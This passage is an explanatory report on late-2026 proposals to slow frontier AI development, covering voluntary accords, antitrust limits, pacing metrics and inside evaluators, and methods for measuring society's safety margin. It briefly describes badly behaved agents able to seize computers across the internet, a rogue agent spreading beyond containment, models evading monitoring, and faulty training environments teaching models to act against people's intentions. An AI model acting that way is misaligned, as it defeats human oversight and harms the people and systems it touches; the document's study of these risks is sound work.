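1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
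2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could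 greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all endorsed a slowdown within a day.

They did not mean a halt. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) quote Altman as saying that progress would continue to be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". They also report how Amodei ranked possible international agreements, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause or a substantial limit on the overall rate of development. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War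 treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing The Frontier*. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei's essay had given Beijing some reason for suspicion, since it warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. His plan would have China accept limits while it was behind, and he wanted the United States to keep its export controls. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leading state gets its rival to agree to such a deal by sharing other discoveries.

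On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

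### What companies and governments had done by December

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet every deadline without delaying the training of its next model.

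Britain's plans were at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which the British government hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
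- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The principles don't include a limit on speed, which may make them easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

| Proposal | What people had agreed | What they had done by early December |
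|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic committed itself and Altman said OpenAI would follow | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies signed, then accepted dates | The first deadlines were still weeks away |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | The White House announced steps to establish one in September | Amodei welcomed the steps but wanted broader cooperation |
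| Manchester Compact | No agreement yet | Britain had published four principles |
| Common limit on AI capabilities | No agreement yet | OpenAI and Anthropic had published data and compared ways to set one |

Amodei wanted a law to make the companies' commitments compulsory. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced AI more generally. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

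### The antitrust objection

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step in Amodei's plan, because a court could treat a joint promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly as an illegal agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that the government could grant waivers, an idea the industry's critics took up.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If all the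 leading companies slow down together, the company in front keeps its lead.

The critics have some historical support. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. If the government was right, their cooperation delayed safer technology.

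One reply is that companies can do much of the work without an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, or for new laws, before addressing safety. Each company can independently admit evaluators and publish its measurements. American law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for rules that would bind them all, as many of their employees did in July. If a government then sets the limit, officials who don't profit from it can decide how strict it should be and apply it to new companies too.

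This reply works better for safety standards than for pacing. A company can hire an auditor without losing much to its rivals, but it could lose a great deal if it alone held back its best model. Companies therefore need a joint agreement most on pacing, which is also the kind of agreement that most resembles a cartel. A government could permit or impose one, but in 2026 the American government did not want to slow down.

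### What inspectors would have to check

A pacing agreement needs a measure of progress that developers can't easily manipulate. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Developers would commit not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

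Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models over time, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December by publishing the same data for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies usually keep such data secret, so this was a small example of one rival reciprocating another's openness. But Kaplan saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

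First, loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the scores Kaplan used to show this, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
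|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the others | 137 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, although o3 was more capable.

The second problem is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one character in 1,000 is a Z, and a developer trains a model to give Z a probability of only e⁻¹⁰⁰. Each Z then adds 100 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.1 per character. If the loss would otherwise have been 0.5 per character, it now looks 20% worse, though the model can do almost everything it could before.

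Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Developers could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly when it rose.

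Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, because a concrete number is harder to manipulate than, for instance, a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan suggests also tracking what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power among uses.

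Even a good measure is useless if a developer can report false figures or leave a model out of its reports. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see an unreleased one or watch how a company trains it. Evaluators inside the company can do both, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

An early test of this method showed its value and its limits. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers move faster. It let METR disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on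 the missing evidence.

Anthropic's reason makes sense if the aim is to slow the race, but it means rivals can't check METR's reasoning and so have to trust its judgement. METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Their work may also get harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating research were becoming harder to measure.

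Inspections are still worth having because a joint slowdown depends on many promises. Each of the six companies in the accord would have to rely on the other five. If each of those five is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is only 59%, below the 75% that the stag hunters needed. If inspections raise each company's reliability to 98%, that chance rises to about 90%.

No company could give evaluators the right to enter a Chinese or American government laboratory. Governments could count advanced chips and monitor how much electricity large data centres use, since training the best models takes a great deal of both. But better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips, and the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Inspectors would need access to the work itself to tell which the chips are doing. Forethought's confidential monitoring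 could provide that access in principle, but its most useful versions don't yet exist.

### Is the problem easier than people assume?

In April, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) questioned in *An easy coordination problem?* whether coordination was really the obstacle. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all said that AI was a huge risk to humanity. Grace doubted that a pause would fail if these four wanted one. They were rich, powerful and persuasive, and Hassabis had been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She asked what would stop them from approaching China's leader, and whether they had nothing he wanted. She thought they were not trying as hard as they could.

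Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the incentives make a slowdown unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of over a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. He calls the companies' situation "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But this description fits an assurance game better, since in a prisoner's dilemma each company would race even with that assurance.

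In September, most of the leaders said within a day that they wanted a slowdown, which supports Grace's point that their willingness to say so was not the obstacle. It is harder to tell how much they would sacrifice for one. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, citing safety, which is more convincing than a statement because it required a sacrifice. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

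Grace's argument is weaker on enforcement. The company leaders met with the president, and the result was a page of voluntary commitments with no limit on how fast they could develop AI. They can't lift antitrust restrictions or make a treaty with China, and the president, who could do both, had said he wanted to stay ahead. Grace could reply that one meeting was hardly their best effort, and that they could have refused to sign without a joint limit. None of them is known to have tried this, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

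Three months is also a short time for diplomacy. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. The ozone layer could withstand that delay. If Amodei's estimate is right, agents capable of taking over much of the internet could appear between March and September 2027, and Britain may still be negotiating the Manchester Compact by then.

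## How the remaining margin could be measured

Nobody can measure society's safety margin the way scientists could measure the remaining ozone layer while governments argued over CFCs. Race models show which changes would make a disaster more likely, and laboratory games show how often AI agents cooperate, but neither measures how much harm society could survive. Engineers, historians and forecasters have methods that might come closer.

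### Load and capacity

Bridge engineers don't know exactly how heavy the traffic will be or how strong each batch of steel is. They treat both the load and the bridge's capacity as uncertain, and calculate the chance that the load will exceed the capacity.

Suppose a bridge's capacity and load are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Capacity averages 4, load averages 2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The gap, capacity minus load, then averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The bridge fails when the gap falls below zero, which is 1.41 standard deviations below average. This happens about 8% of the time.

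| Change | Average capacity | Average load | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 8% |
| Load rises | 4 | 3 | 1.41 | 24% |
| Load and capacity both rise | 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 8% |
| Load and capacity both vary twice as much | 4 | 2 | 2.83 | 24% |
| Heavy loads tend to come when capacity is low (correlation of −0.5) | 4 | 2 | 1.73 | 12% |

For a society, the load could be the harm that coordination failures cause in a decade, and the capacity could be how much harm the society can absorb or undo. Better agreements would reduce the load, and greater resilience would raise the capacity. The fourth row shows that a more erratic world can be as dangerous as one with a heavier load. The last row fits a cyberattack that also disables the hospitals and power stations people need to recover from it. A society facing an 8% risk every decade would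 have a 44% chance of lasting a century, compared with 6% if the risk were 24%.

These percentages come from invented numbers, and no one knows how to replace them with real ones. Engineers measure load and strength in the same unit, and they can break a few beams to find out how strong the rest are. Harm to a civilisation could mean deaths, lost output or lost control over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need not share a scale, since a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of a terrible disaster could rebuild. It also describes a "capability–control gap" between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, but according to the paper, neither has an agreed measure. The engineers' method can therefore show how the risk would respond to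 a change in load or strength, but not whether such a change has happened.

### Near misses

Near misses could reveal a shrinking margin before a disaster. In the bridge example, a near miss is a period when the load comes within 1 unit of the capacity without exceeding it. Near misses make up about 17% of the periods that society survives when the load averages 2, and 34% when it averages 3. Detecting this change takes a long record, because even if the average load stayed at 2, ten periods would contain three or more near misses about a quarter of the time.

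The best-known near misses involve nuclear weapons. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone nearly used one. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes to the Atlantic. The United States told Moscow that it would drop practice depth charges, but nobody told the submarines. When the charges hit one submarine, B-59, its captain couldn't reach Moscow and thought that war might already have begun. "We're going to blast them now!" he said. A launch from B-59 required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to wait for orders.

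During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, watch commander Stanislav Petrov suspected an error and persuaded his superiors to wait for confirmation, according to The Week's *Nuclear near-misses*. Lewis and colleagues conclude from such cases that the world has been lucky, because individuals often had to depart from protocol to prevent a launch.

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that the incidents were not as close as others had claimed. Some of the evidence in *Too Close for Comfort* supports him. The commander of another submarine, B-130, ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes, but mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for reluctance.

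On the submarine B-59, both a safeguard and luck helped prevent a launch. The captain wanted to fire, but three officers had to agree. On the other three submarines, two officers could have authorised a launch, so it was partly luck that the stricter rule applied on B-59.

CRASSH, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a map of the routes to nuclear war. Most of the stages on it have already happened, though each seldom leads to the next. Suppose a false alarm happens every year and three further steps separate it from war. If each step has a 10% chance of following from the last, the yearly risk of war is 0.1%. If a political crisis raises each chance to 30%, the risk is 2.7%, or 27 times as high. Safeguards that work well in calm years may therefore give little protection when leaders expect an attack.

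The absence of war is strong evidence against the most alarming interpretation. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), which questions how serious the threat was. If all 13 cases had carried a one-in-three risk, the chance of escaping war every time would have been about 0.5%. It would have been 51% with a 5% risk in each case and 88% with a 1% risk, so the peaceful outcome can't settle whether the typical near miss carried a 1% or a 5% risk. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, which they weren't, since four of them date from October and November 1962.

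People's behaviour provides separate evidence. *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a 2020 blog post, presents the dispute as a conversation between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist would have given only a 30% chance to decades without nuclear war, but also a 30% chance to each of various reckless acts that the optimist would have put at 5%. If the optimist gave peace a 90% chance, the decades without nuclear war favour the optimist by three to one, while each reckless act that occurred favours the pessimist by six to one.

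The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that some unknown filter probably stops reckless acts from becoming catastrophes. He may be right, but nobody can check whether an unknown filter still works. If the filter was that people like Arkhipov and Petrov had time to doubt what they were told, faster automated weapons could remove it.

Near misses also become public slowly. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be a small part of a much longer list, and the rest may stay secret for decades. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, thinks a fuller list could at least help set a lower bound on the risk. It would be much less useful as a warning, because a fall in the number of known cases since 2002 could mean greater safety or only that governments haven't yet opened their files.

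### What people can learn from having survived

Near misses are easier to study than extinctions, which leave nobody to record them. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) describes a man who looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because he searched only among survivors. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, the evidence would have been strong. Philosophers disagree about which of these cases a surviving civilisation resembles.

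*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that could have killed them. In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption and five survive one. Only five of the 55 surviving worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so the risk of an eruption looks 5.5 times smaller than it is.

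Thomas accepts the arithmetic but objects that it takes the 50% chance as given. People who don't know the chance should also consider how likely they were to survive at all. If they look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, that history is about 72 times more likely with a one in 11 chance of eruption per period than with a one in two chance. The survivors should therefore trust the frequency they observe, just as someone who flips a coin many times should.

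A reader of the 2020 post calculated how much difference this makes. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at handling nuclear weapons. If it is good, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only 5% of people do, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If it is bad, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Everyone has survived, which is seven times as likely if humanity is good at this, so ordinary reasoning gives an 87.5% chance that it is. The rival approach uses only what a typical survivor would see. About 99% of survivors live in an undamaged world if humanity is good and 91% do if it is bad, so the chance that humanity is good rises only from 50% to 52%.

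Thomas has the better argument. A Martian who had watched the Earth from safety would have the same record of eruptions as the people living there, and it is hard to see why they should draw different conclusions. The disagreement also matters less for disasters that leave most people alive. No disaster caused by humans has killed 10% of the world's population, and almost everyone would have survived to notice one that did.

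But even on Thomas's account, people can't infer from their survival that they are safe. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Survival is also evidence about past conditions, which AI may change. If the yearly risk rose from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without nuclear war would fall only from 90% to 82%, and most people who lived through that decade would see no difference.

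### Is humanity's ability close to what AI requires?

Someone asked online why human coordination ability seems to be within a factor of ten of what AI safety requires, rather than far higher or far lower. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, replied that a much less able humanity would probably have died out in an earlier crisis, and a much more able one wouldn't have come so close to disaster. People also ask the question when they face an unusually large risk. He concluded that the dangers people worry about will tend to lie near the limit of their ability.

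In his simple model, challenges arrive at random each year, and their difficulty follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He didn't publish a calculation, but we can add one by assuming that one challenge arrives every year for 80 years. Civilisation ends if a challenge exceeds its ability, and a close call is a challenge that comes within half a unit of that ability.

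| Humanity's ability | Chance of surviving 80 years | Chance of surviving with at least one close call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About one in a million | About one in a million |
| 2 | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 90% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 1.6% |

A history of survival with close calls fits an ability of 2 or 3 much better than 1 or 4, as Manheim argued. But if Tertrais is right that the calls weren't so close, an ability of 4 or more fits the history well.

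The inference from past crises to AI is weaker. If humanity's ability is 3, only about 6% of the challenges harder than 2 would also be harder than 3, so even a worrying challenge would usually be manageable. This assumes that AI comes from the same distribution as earlier dangers and that extremely hard challenges are rare. If AI raises the average difficulty by 1 unit, the yearly chance of failure rises from about one in 740 to one in 44, and nothing in the historical record would show it. Manheim noted that some crisis will eventually exceed human ability unless the range of difficulty is narrow or ability grows fast enough. His argument can explain why humanity's margin was modest in the past, but we can't use it to tell whether the margin is shrinking now.

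### Checking each barrier

Before a machine fails, engineers can use a standard failure-mode analysis to list the ways it could fail and score each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki adapted this method in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, without assigning scores or estimating the probability of extinction. They examined six barriers that could stop a misaligned AI system from causing permanent harm: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery.

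Treating the barriers as independent can make the remaining margin look far larger than it is. If each of six barriers failed 20% of the time and the failures were unrelated, all six would fail together about once in 15,600 attempts. If a shared flaw, such as reliance on the same faulty model, defeated all six 1% of the time, they would fail together more than 150 times as often.

The Sienickis also show that a sensible measure, the recovery rate, can fall even as outcomes improve. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and society recovers in eight of them. A reform then prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the other two. Society now recovers in two of the remaining three, so the recovery rate falls from 80% to 67%, although the number of futures with permanent loss has halved. Their full calculation also includes futures in which people lose control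 without any catastrophe, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The method becomes more useful when researchers measure individual steps, such as the chance of detecting a dangerous action in time or of stopping it once it is detected. Load and capacity can then both be measured in time. Suppose a rogue AI agent needs ten hours to spread too far to be contained, and people need four hours to notice it and five to shut it down. The margin is one hour. If a newer agent needs only six hours, the margin falls to minus three hours, even though people respond just as quickly. In the PHP emergency, the margin was about minus four days, because the fix came that long after the attack that Amazon recorded.

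Regular drills could reveal that the margin was shrinking before a disaster occurred. But they would cover only failures someone had anticipated, and quick recovery from a local attack is weak evidence that a whole society could recover from a global one.

### Counting incidents

Records of real accidents can include failures that nobody thought of, but an incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and count it as relevant. If 70% of incidents pass each filter, about 12% reach the database. At 80%, about 26% do, so the number of recorded incidents more than doubles even if the real number stays the same.

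*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people send the AI Incident Database more reports when AI attracts more public attention, but fewer as particular failures become routine. It says underreporting is probably the larger problem.

Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that its method was more likely to capture sudden, alarming events than harms such as growing dependence, which rarely produce anything to report. A gradual loss of human control would be hard to detect for the same reason. In Critch's production web, for example, every board could stop meeting without creating an incident.

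Near-miss reports would make the records more useful as a warning. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that people or software catch before they do harm, and points to aviation's well-established confidential reporting system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges official incident reporting partly by whether it explicitly covers near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, so someone also has to study them.

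If reporting rules stay the same, a rise in near misses could indicate a shrinking margin for common failures such as fraud or software faults. Analysts would need to track the total number of incidents as well as the rate per use. If AI use doubles and serious incidents rise from 100 to 150, the rate falls by 25%, but society has to absorb 50% more incidents.

### Asking experts

Experts can consider dangers that have left no record and warn about them before anything happens, but their estimates differ widely. The 2020 blog post describes two camps among people working to prevent existential risks, one putting the risk from AI at 1–10% and the other at 40–80%. Some of that gap may come from different definitions and time horizons, so the estimates are hard to compare unless forecasters state both.

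Nobody can score these forecasts in the usual way. Survival is 2.4 times as likely if the risk is 5% as it is if the risk is 60%, so surviving would be modest evidence for the optimists, and we would have that evidence only after the period was over. Kennedy's estimate has the same problem, because a crisis with a one-in-three chance of war still ends peacefully two times out of three. A change in an expert's forecast is also ambiguous. When Critch lowered his estimates, the danger might have fallen, or he might have learned that it had always been smaller than he thought.

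Forecasts about shorter periods and smaller events are more useful. Experts could predict how many hours companies will need next year to detect a rogue agent in a drill, or how many days software maintainers will need to fix a serious flaw. Comparing those predictions with the results would show within a year which experts had been reliable. Skill at predicting repair times might not carry over to predicting catastrophes, but if reliable forecasters expected attackers to speed up faster than defenders, governments would have a warning while they could still act.
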